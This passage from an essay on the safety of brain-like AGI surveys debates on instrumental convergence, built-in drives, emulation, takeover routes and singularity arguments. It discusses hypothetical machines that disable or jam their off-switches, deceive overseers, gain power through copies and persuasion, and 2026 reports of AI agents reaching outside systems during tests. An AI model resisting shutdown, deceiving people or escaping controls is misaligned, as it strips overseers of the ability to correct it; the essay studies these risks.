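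The builders could instead stop at the map and only ask it questions. Byrnes found this attractive for a while but came to doubt that such a system would be very capable. People working on a hard problem break it into parts and give up on dead ends, and he thinks they learn to do this because it has worked before. A system that learned only to predict would have no such guidance. Byrnes isn't certain, and if he is wrong, Hawkins's map could be both useful and fairly safe, at least as long as nobody connected it to a robot.

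### Evolution supplied the kindness as well

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, reached a conclusion similar to Hawkins's. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Clever primates rose in rank and had more offspring. But they wrote that intelligence no more creates that drive than horns do, and that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, so they can serve whatever goals people give them.

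Zador and LeCun drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males have looser ties and often fight over mates. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The elephants are good evidence that an animal can be intelligent without an urge to dominate. But evolution also shaped whatever makes the females cooperate. A machine that didn't evolve by natural selection would lack that too, and it would have no more reason to be considerate than to be cruel.

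Research on rodents supports the same conclusion. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes reports that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. He expects the human hypothalamus to be similar. If he is right, leaving it out of a machine would remove the basis of compassion as well as rage. Byrnes also cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can be very competent while caring little about anyone else.

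### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where several well-known researchers argued about it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, replied that his worry had never depended on machines having a drive to dominate. He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. The robot's best course is to press the button, however small the chance that the person would switch it off.

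Zador objected that killing people is dangerous for a robot, because others might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He and Russell can both be right, depending on two probabilities: p, the chance that the person switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and q, the chance that attacking her goes wrong and the coffee never arrives. The robot succeeds with probability 1 − p if it leaves her alone and 1 − q if it attacks, so attacking improves its chances only if q is smaller than p. In Russell's example q is zero, so any risk from the person is enough to make attacking worthwhile for the robot. If p is 1% and q is 5%, attacking lowers its chance of success from 99% to 95%.

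But the robot may have nonviolent options. If it could jam its off-switch with only a 0.1% chance of trouble, its chance of success would rise to 99.9%. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around the switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. So Zador's objection makes violence seem less likely but does little to rule out deception or sabotage.

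LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. But a machine running a factory or a research programme may never finish its task. His main reply was that builders would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. He also expected builders to keep a way to add new terms to the objective whenever the machine behaved badly.

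LeCun is right that a strong enough aversion to harming people would remove the problem. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many such caveats to write down one by one and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell preferred to change the basic design so that a machine is uncertain about what people want and avoids disturbing anything whose value is unclear to it.

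LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found it unremarkable, arguing that laws and incentives always have loopholes, which people correct as the bad effects appear.

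Towards the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objective and must do so when it causes harm. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose objective was bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Instrumental convergence explains how this could happen, because a machine has reason to resist an edit that would stop it from achieving its current objective. Facebook's ranking system couldn't foresee that engineers were about to edit it, so we can learn little from its history about a machine that could foresee an edit and resist it.

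Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, tried to summarise the two sides. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk to humanity's survival. Bengio also worried that mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react as machines and organisations grew more powerful. According to *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the participants didn't significantly change their minds.

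### LeCun's built-in drives

By 2022, LeCun was proposing to give machines something like instincts after all. His paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" sketched a machine inspired by the brain, and slides by LeCun (2023) list its parts. One part estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module calculates the machine's "discomfort", and an "actor" searches for actions that will minimize that discomfort.

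The cost module has two parts, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or a breach of its built-in constraints. The builders hard-wire it, so training can't alter it. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost, much as a value function predicts reward.

In the 2022 paper, LeCun suggested that the intrinsic cost might include pain, hunger when the battery is low, and curiosity. It might also make the machine enjoy human company and praise, feel good when people nearby are happy, and dislike seeing them in pain. The cost would apply to the futures the machine predicts as well as to the present. So a built-in constraint could block a harmful plan before the machine carried it out, which a reward that arrives afterwards can't do. But this fixed constraint would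 have to detect the harm in the machine's own picture of the future, which would keep changing as the machine learned.

The design also weakens an argument LeCun made in 2019, that machines would be easier to control than people because engineers could directly modify their objectives. In the 2022 paper, neither the machine's learning nor anyone outside it can modify the intrinsic cost, because LeCun wants to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. This restriction would protect a good choice of cost, but it would also protect a mistake, which the builders could presumably fix only by switching the machine off and building another.

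Byrnes examines the proposed drives in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A machine that dislikes a low battery, and suspects that people may not recharge it, has a reason to take control of a charger. Pain gives it a reason to control anyone who might hurt it, and curiosity gives it a reason to escape from people who bore it. Each drive sounds harmless but leads to instrumental convergence. Removing these drives wouldn't help much, since many other goals would have the same effect.

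LeCun described the drives for kindness in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to reproduce the scores, then freeze it inside the cost module. The machine could earn high scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Or it might find that some odd visual texture raises the score, and make films full of that texture to watch.

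The raters would never have seen anything like this, so nobody could know in advance how the network would score it. Byrnes doesn't claim that the machine would do exactly these things, and he admits that LeCun may have had a better design in mind. A better judge might also catch the heroin. But until someone specifies how that judge would work, the "empathy" in LeCun's list remains an unsolved problem.

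### Copying the instincts that make people kind

Most people care about others to some extent, which shows that a brain-like system can. Something in the brain must produce that concern, and in *Two paths forward*, Byrnes considers copying that mechanism into what he calls a "social-instinct AGI". Its builders would work out the inborn drives behind human moral feelings and install them in the machine. They would then trust whatever goals grew out of those drives, as parents do with a child, rather than choose the goals themselves. In the alternative, "controlled AGI", the builders decide what the machine should try to do and design it to try to do that.

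Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic that the social-instinct version is feasible than the controlled one, since nature has never produced a controlled AGI. He recommends research on both, partly because builders could combine them. For example, they might give a machine designed for one task human-like social instincts as well, in case it met a situation nobody had planned for.

Builders who copied human instincts would probably leave out rage, the lust for power and schadenfreude, the pleasure people take in others' misfortunes. Byrnes thinks the circuit behind schadenfreude and picking fights is separate from the one behind compassion for friends. If so, the builders could turn off the first and strengthen the second beyond anything found in people. He expects side effects and warns that in other cases the good and bad parts of an instinct may be impossible to separate.

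Builders may not be able to predict the behaviour of a machine with copied human instincts by watching people, because the machine could differ from people in several ways. It probably wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community. Neuroscientists might find only 20% of the relevant circuitry and hope that it accounts for 80% of human social behaviour. Engineers could also give the machine ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull. Byrnes doesn't know whether the extra intelligence would change its motives. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and motives in people, and contrasts two brilliant ones, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was good, and the physicist William Shockley, whom he plainly despises.

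So the builders would need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce morals, and nobody has one.

Many people suggest raising the machine in a loving family. Byrnes replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that the stories often end in serious injury. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, argued that children respond to kind but firm parents because evolution built that response into them. Programmers would have to build it into the machine, and he thought unconditional niceness would be easier to program.

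Upbringing might still matter once the instincts were in place. People from different cultures have very different ideas of a good life, and extreme neglect in childhood does terrible damage. But a grown child who moves to a distant city often drops the habits her parents taught her, and a brain-like machine would also go on learning after it left home, though it might edit its own software to make its childhood wishes permanent. Jilk and colleagues (2017) propose copying the social instincts first and then raising the machine in a family. Byrnes thinks that kind of upbringing would probably work, although he calls this speculation.

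### Mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, expressed the best-known version of this hope at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that people could not stay in charge by dominating machines cleverer than themselves. He proposed giving the machines something like maternal instincts, so that they would care about people even after becoming more powerful. His model was a mother and her baby, the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts into machines.

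LeCun responded that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of what he himself had been proposing for years. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important guardrails. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Hinton's example shows that a more capable being can devote itself to a less capable one. But a baby has only limited control over its mother. Its crying gets it fed, but she makes almost every other decision for it. A machine that felt this way about humanity might protect people but refuse to let them switch it off, because it thought they would be worse off without it. LeCun's submission guardrail addresses this, but it isn't part of the maternal instinct, so builders couldn't get it by copying that instinct. A mother also cares most about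 her own children, so the builders would have to make the machine treat several billion strangers, most of them adults, as its own.

Neuroscience might help with the technical part. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Patrick Mineault and colleagues note that people are the only generally intelligent agents we know of, and that they can cooperate and explore the world safely. The paper assesses several ways of borrowing from the brain, such as using brain data to infer the objectives that guide the brain's learning, fine-tuning AI systems on recordings of brain activity, and inspecting artificial networks with the methods of neuroscience.

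Inferring the brain's own goals is closest to Byrnes's approach, because it could give programmers something to put in a reward function. Fine-tuning on brain recordings might prevent some misunderstandings by teaching a machine to see and categorise the world more as people do. But that wouldn't ensure good goals, since a kind person and a cruel one can see a scene in much the same way and want different things.

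### Copying a whole person

With whole brain emulation, researchers would not have to find the instincts. A sufficiently accurate copy of a decent woman's brain would have her conscience, along with everything else about her. At first, the copy would also be much closer to an ordinary human being than any social-instinct AGI, so her past behaviour would be some guide to how it would act.

The emulation would still be a separate person. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins imagined an upload announcing that it no longer needs the biological original, who is still alive and objects. He compared uploads to his two daughters, who resemble him but don't feel that they are him. An emulation might therefore develop interests that conflict with those of the original and of other people. Its owner could also run thousands of copies, speed them up or edit them, and nobody knows how well a good character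 would last under those conditions.

In "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" (2013), Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, and Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, concluded that these risks probably depend on the order in which the research happens. Emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. They were less sure, but thought it might also be safer if researchers could scan brains before fully understanding them, because there would be more emulations at the start.

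Eckersley and Sandberg also thought the risk from emulation depended a lot on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from theft, but it could destabilise world politics if that time is easy to steal. They tentatively favoured open research on emulation, provided the computers running it could be kept secure.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom worried more about the research leading up to emulation. He argued that it would reveal how parts of the brain function, and that somebody might copy those parts in an AI before emulation was ready. Such an AI would use some of the brain's methods without having a human character, and its makers would only partly understand it. He thought it might be more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI designed without copying the brain. Even if emulation came first, he argued, humanity would later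 face a second risky transition, from emulations to artificial minds.

The two accounts are compatible, because Eckersley and Sandberg mainly ask what would happen once emulations existed, while Bostrom asks whether trying to build them would produce something else first. In Byrnes's terms, the worst such outcome would be a machine with a copied learning subsystem and an improvised steering subsystem. If neuroscientists understand the cortex before anyone can copy a person, pursuing emulation could produce the kind of machine its supporters hoped to avoid.

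### What neuroscience could settle, and what it couldn't

Neuroscience could settle a good part of the argument about instincts. In *Conclusion*, the last essay of his series, Byrnes asks researchers to find out exactly what the circuits of the steering subsystem compute, and how they lead, after a lifetime of learning, to social and moral behaviour. The answer would show whether compassion can be separated from spite and whether there is anything compact enough to copy. Experiments on how far ordinary thinking depends on reward would bear on how much Hawkins's map could do by itself.

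The order of discoveries also matters, and it depends partly on what people choose to study. Byrnes believes that further work on the cortex will do almost nothing to give machines good motives, while work on the hypothalamus and brainstem could help a lot. Hawkins, by contrast, has created a non-profit organisation, the Thousand Brains Project, to turn his theory of the neocortex into AI technology, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*.

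Brain research can't show whether companies would be satisfied with a map, because that depends on how people behave. LeCun predicts that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. Byrnes predicts the opposite. Safeguards that require caution or human approval slow a machine down, so he expects competition to replace controlled machines with mostly controlled ones, and later with slightly controlled ones. He expects the same pressure to favour selfish social-instinct AGIs over generous ones. Facebook's history partly supports both predictions, because the company chose a bad objective and later changed it.

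They also disagree about when builders should work on a machine's motives. In 2019, LeCun said that until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous and reasonably intelligent machine, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels. Three years later he published a sketch of such a design. Byrnes compared it to a plan to breed a new intelligent species, with only a few vague sentences on how the species would come to care about humans. He thought all other work on such a plan should stop until somebody had solved that problem.

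## Could such a machine gain enough power to endanger humanity?

A machine with bad goals can endanger humanity only if it can overcome people who want to stop it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that talk of "superintelligence" obscures this condition. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they distinguish two things that the word "intelligence" conflates, capability and power. By power they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. For example, a chess champion locked in a cell keeps her capability but has very little power.

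### What software can do that a brain can't

Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while computer chips switch billions of times a second. A brain-like machine wouldn't think millions of times faster than a person, because a chip needs many steps to imitate one neuron and the brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. But its owner could often speed it up by buying better hardware, which nobody can do for a brain. A machine that thought a hundred times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in less than four days, although it would still have to wait for experiments, deliveries and people.

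The machine's owner could also copy it. Suppose a company trains a machine on 100,000 chips, and each copy needs ten chips to run. When training ends, the company can run 10,000 copies on the same chips. If each copy works ten times as fast as a person, for 168 hours a week instead of 40, the copies do the work of 420,000 employees. These numbers are invented, but some people expect something like this soon from today's AI. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of it software.

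Geoffrey Hinton stresses the further advantage that identical copies of a neural network can pool what each has learned. Two copies start with the same settings, and training each on different material produces different adjustments to those settings. Because each setting does the same job in both copies, averaging the adjustments gives both copies the benefit of both sets of material. Two people can't do this, because no synapse in one brain corresponds exactly to a synapse in another. They have to put what they know into words, which is slow and loses most of it. Hinton compares the copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them has learned it.

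Copies of a network can pool what they learn only if their hardware runs every copy identically. Hinton has also described "mortal" computers, whose networks learn to exploit the quirks of one chip, so what they learn can't be transferred to another. Some neuromorphic hardware might be like this. A brain-like machine on such hardware would lose much of its advantage over people.

The copies would also need goals that let them cooperate. Ten thousand machines that all want cancer cured could divide up the work, but if each wants its own reward button pressed, they would be rivals unless they could make a deal.

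### Ordinary ways to gain power

In the first essay of his series, Byrnes argues that a machine might overpower humanity without science-fiction weapons, since people have taken over companies and countries with money, followers and ordinary weapons. An AGI could have a thousand lifetimes of experience and be at least as charismatic as anyone in history, he argues. If it had no body, it could pay someone to carry a camera and microphone and tell that person what to say. He notes that even if Jeff Bezos never left his house again, he would still be better than almost anyone at starting a profitable company.

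A lone machine would have to outwit only the people who were able to stop it and wanted to, not all eight billion at once. Byrnes expects people to disagree about AGI even more than they do about vaccines, where the data are solid and few businesses gain by misleading anyone. Companies making large profits from the machines would have a strong motive to play down the danger, and many people would be working for the machines without knowing it or without minding.

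The objection still has some force, because complicated plots tend to be discovered. If a machine's plan depended on a hundred separate deceptions, each with a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A machine that understood this would choose a simpler plan or wait for a better opportunity. The risk of discovery therefore makes an early or elaborate takeover less likely, but it matters less for a machine that gains power openly by being useful.

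To switch such a machine off, someone would have to notice the problem, know where all the copies were and be willing to lose the income from them. Byrnes compares the owners of such machines to slaveholders, who profited from people who hated them and were watching for a chance to revolt. Each owner might see the risk and still carry on, because an owner who stopped alone would only lose business to a competitor.

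*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes to one school the stronger view that if people switched on a superintelligent AI before solving alignment, they could never regain control. Some members of that school expect that it could take over a person's mind through a text-only terminal. That seems overconfident. Persuasive people sometimes talk others into terrible things, but they don't succeed with everyone, and a machine remains vulnerable as long as it needs electricity from a grid run by people.

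The remaining hope is that good machines would stop bad ones. If most AGIs were trustworthy, they could watch the others and would be just as fast and numerous. But this assumes that somebody knows how to build a trustworthy AGI, and Byrnes thinks nobody does. It also assumes that the guards would not all fail together, and the copying that makes machines powerful also makes such a failure more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given design is treacherous. The chance that ten guards are all treacherous is one in ten billion if each has an independent design, but 10% if they are all copies of one design.

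Even trustworthy guards might lose if attack is easier than defence, as the same school believes it is with advanced technology. Unlike an attacker, a guard that respected the law would also have to ask permission before entering a computer or seizing a bank account.

### How long would it need people?

Byrnes concedes that a machine that depends on human industry has a reason not to destroy it. Such a machine would need people to run the power stations, replace broken chips and make the machines that make the chips. A competent planner would know that if it killed everyone on its first day of freedom, it would soon stop working.

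Byrnes thinks the machine's dependence on people may last only years. He expects manufacturers to mass-produce cheap robot bodies as soon as there are algorithms that can pilot them. People would build the robots to sell them, so the machine would not have to build a robot army in secret. At some point the robots could run the mines, factories and power stations without human help.

Nobody has a good estimate of how long that would take. Chip-making depends on a long chain of specialised suppliers, and a new plant costs billions of dollars. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, which gives some idea of how long it takes to build equipment and make it reliable. They may be a poor guide to how fast a brain-like machine would pick up new skills, because a person learns to drive in a few dozen hours and the machine might learn at closer to that rate. The process could take only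 years if robots are already common when the machine turns against people, but decades seems more likely if it had to start from today's industry.

A machine's dependence on human workers also protects people from extinction more than from subjection. It gives the machine a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. If the machine took control of governments and left everyone at work, humanity's prospects could still be permanently and drastically reduced, which is an existential risk too.

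### The case that AI will stay under control

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case against a takeover. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They expect AI to take decades to change the economy, because it takes time for engineers to turn new methods into products, for people to learn to use them, and for organisations to rearrange themselves around them.

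Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following a similar path. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

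Where mistakes are dangerous, people have good reason to be slow to hand decisions to machines. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. After failures like that, hospitals won't quickly give up control.

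All this limits the power that people give to machines, but a machine that breaks the rules doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that human criminals can cause harm without going through the slow process of adoption by organisations. Their reassurance about misuse therefore depends on defenders keeping ahead of attackers, and they want governments to spread defences across society. A machine acting against its owners would be in much the same position as a human attacker, so slow adoption would offer little protection once the machine had the skills to attack.

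For that case, they argue separately that people can control an AI system without aligning it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that this didn't even seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthrough. Many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, regulators introduced new curbs after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part. These curbs included circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, and a program can't trade during a halt however clever it becomes.

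The existence of external limits is a good answer to anyone who thinks that capability automatically turns into power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* treats that assumption as the main point of disagreement. But the limits last only as long as people maintain them, and people might remove them because the machines are profitable. The same paper predicts that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China will hurry AI past some of the obstacles.

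Byrnes often asks people who want AI to remain a tool whether they expect AGIs eventually to found and run almost all companies. If so, people will have legally handed over most economic power, without any machine having to escape human control. Anyone who says no has to explain what would stop AGIs once they were better and cheaper at the job. Narayanan and Kapoor say no, and expect people and organisations to keep control, with a growing share of human work consisting of supervising AI. That would probably require laws that keep people in charge even where it costs money, since a company could often undercut its competitors by supervising its machines less.

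Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will far surpass people at the skills a takeover would need. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that evolution had never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there was no reason to think they were near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes more from tools than from biology, and that people will have AI tools too. But a machine could also get a good deal of help by paying people, which would not require persuading them to act against their interests.

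The biggest difficulty with applying *AI as Normal Technology* to brain-like AGI is the essay's limited time horizon. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's but does not try to predict what comes after, which it compares to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. It also rejects superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent. A machine that could found and run a company for years without help might lie beyond the period the essay covers, and comparisons with electricity tell us little about such a machine because electricity doesn't make plans. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true and stresses how different AI may be from "normal" technology.

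### Would it improve itself without limit?

In I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion," a machine that kept designing better machines might soon be far beyond any human control. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the most careful argument that this won't happen. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the claim that machines would quickly become thousands of times more intelligent than people once they reached human-level intelligence, though he doesn't deny that they could reach it.

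He first shows how strong the claim is. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In Nick Bostrom's model, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Curves like this have misled people before. In 1960, researchers fitted one to the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite by 2026.

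Thorstad then gives reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies spent far more money and hired far more people.

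Bottlenecks would also slow the process. Suppose that thinking takes nine-tenths of the time needed to improve a machine, and building hardware takes the rest. If thinking becomes a hundred times faster and building doesn't, the work takes 0.9/100 + 0.1 = 0.109 of its former time, so it goes about nine times as fast. Even if thinking took no time at all, the work would go only ten times as fast. Heat, energy and the size of atoms also limit the chips.

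His last argument is that in chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

The chess example is weaker than it seems. Elo points measure players' strength, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so an 800-point lead means odds of 100 to 1. A steady gain in points is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning, and the odds matter more in a contest. Power in the real world may not work like chess, though, since Elo doesn't measure how often the stronger player gets to play.

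The argument from diminishing returns isn't conclusive either. Bostrom says that the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. If machines do all the research, their effort depends on their own intelligence I. Suppose effort grows as Iᵃ and difficulty as Iᵇ. Then

rate of growth = k × Iᵃ⁻ᵇ

where k is a constant. If a − b is 1, intelligence grows exponentially. If it is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if it is more than 1, growth accelerates towards a vertical line. Thorstad has good evidence that b is above zero. But suppose that b is 0.5 and that each improvement makes the machines both better at research and cheaper to copy, so that a is 2. Then a − b is 1.5 and there is an explosion, at least until it hits a bottleneck. If a is 1, there isn't. Nobody has measured either number for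 a brain-like machine.

Thorstad discusses a similar case. Bostrom suggested that progress might speed up after the first whole brain emulation, because its makers could simplify the simulation and copy other people's brains. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but he sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. He points out that Bostrom also expected diminishing returns before long.

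*Rebooting the Singularity* defends the idea of a singularity against critics like Thorstad, but defines it more modestly, as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. Both sides could be right, because AI could speed up research a great deal for a while without becoming a thousand times more intelligent than people.

Machines could take over without an intelligence explosion, though. The 10,000 copies in the earlier example might be dangerous enough to do so if they shared a goal that conflicted with humanity's, even if they were only as intelligent as capable people, because they would work faster and around the clock. If Thorstad is right, far more intelligent machines are less likely to follow very quickly, so people would probably have more time to notice trouble and respond.

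### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, this dispute was almost entirely hypothetical. In 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, and some AI laboratories reported that AI agents (LLMs that can carry out tasks with software tools) had reached real outside systems during tests. These reports are evidence that a system can act in ways its makers never intended and that the barriers around a test can fail.

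They are much weaker evidence about a takeover, because reaching an outside system is far less than gaining lasting power over people. A machine trying to take over would presumably also be more secretive, so we can't use the cases people discovered to judge how well they would detect one.

LLM agents are also not brain-like machines in Byrnes's sense, so their behaviour is better evidence about the barriers than about a brain-like machine's motives. A barrier that fails to hold an LLM agent during a test is unlikely to hold a more capable planner that is trying to get out.

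## How far off are machines that work like a brain?

Researchers are trying to build a brain-like machine in two ways. Some want to copy a brain in such detail that the copy behaves like the original. Others want to find out how the brain learns and write a program that learns the same way. The people copying brains can measure their progress, and they are still a very long way from copying a human brain. It is much harder to judge how far the second group has left to go, because nobody knows how many discoveries are missing.

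### Copying a brain

To emulate an animal's brain, researchers first record the activity of its neurons while the animal is alive. After it dies, they cut the brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. This gives them a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. They then build a computer model with the same wiring and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings.

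*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them by the same internal causes as the brain. The report's example is an LLM trained on a woman's diary. It might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would recall the holiday or report that it had no memory of it.

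By this standard, nobody has fully emulated even a worm. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Today's models reproduce some of its behaviour. But a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, and researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

The fruit fly is the most impressive case so far. In 2024, a collaboration called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent the equivalent of 33 years of work correcting it. Correcting a neuron with FlyWire's software took 19 minutes, while reconstructing one in 2018 took a person about 11 hours.

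Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues turned the map into a working model. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team had to tune only one number, the strength of every synapse, which they adjusted until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons caused a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts to fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They compared 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct.

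This is a remarkable result for a model with one tuned number, but it covers two behaviours that biologists already understood well. The model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, and it treats dopamine as just another signal that makes neurons fire. It also never learns, whereas a real male fly remembers being rejected by a female.

In March 2026, a start-up called Eon Systems appeared to have gone much further. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company said it had connected an emulation of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, which then performed several behaviours. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, says the chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that Eon had uploaded a fly, and that the news got millions of views. Eon was more modest in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied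 Fly* (2026), calling the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that several neuroscientists asked how the brain model could control a body when Eon didn't seem to have modelled the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Some accused the company of gross misrepresentation. Other teams had already built virtual flies that walk and fly, including one whose controller learned by reinforcement and imitation and used no connectome. So a video of a walking fly is little evidence about its brain model unless the makers show which part of the system controls the walking. Modelling the nerve cord is at least within reach, since researchers have now mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, about 166,000 neurons in all.

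### From a fly to a person

A mouse brain is much harder to map. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The map contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The consortium had also recorded about 75,000 neurons in the same region while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what a neuron is connected to with what it does. But most of the map comes from software that still makes mistakes. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells.

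A later simulation models the whole mouse cortex differently. Researchers from Japan and the United States used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, to simulate almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). They divided each neuron into many compartments and calculated the flow of charged atoms through each one. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to calculate.

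The Fugaku team reproduced the scale and electrical detail of a mouse cortex, but not the cortex of any particular mouse. They took the wiring from databases that combine measurements from many animals, because nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse cortex. The published video in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest, so it isn't evidence that the model could see or find food. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, told GEN that it was "a technical feat, but it's only the first step". Anton Arkhipov, his co-author on the 2025 report, called it a technical milestone in remarks reported by GeekWire.

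Some networks already have as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues built one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics chips. It has less than a third of the estimated 164 trillion synapses in the human neocortex alone. The team used brain scans to estimate the density of neurons in each small block of tissue and the chance that two blocks were connected. They then tuned the network's activity to resemble scans of people looking at pictures, and reached a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex.

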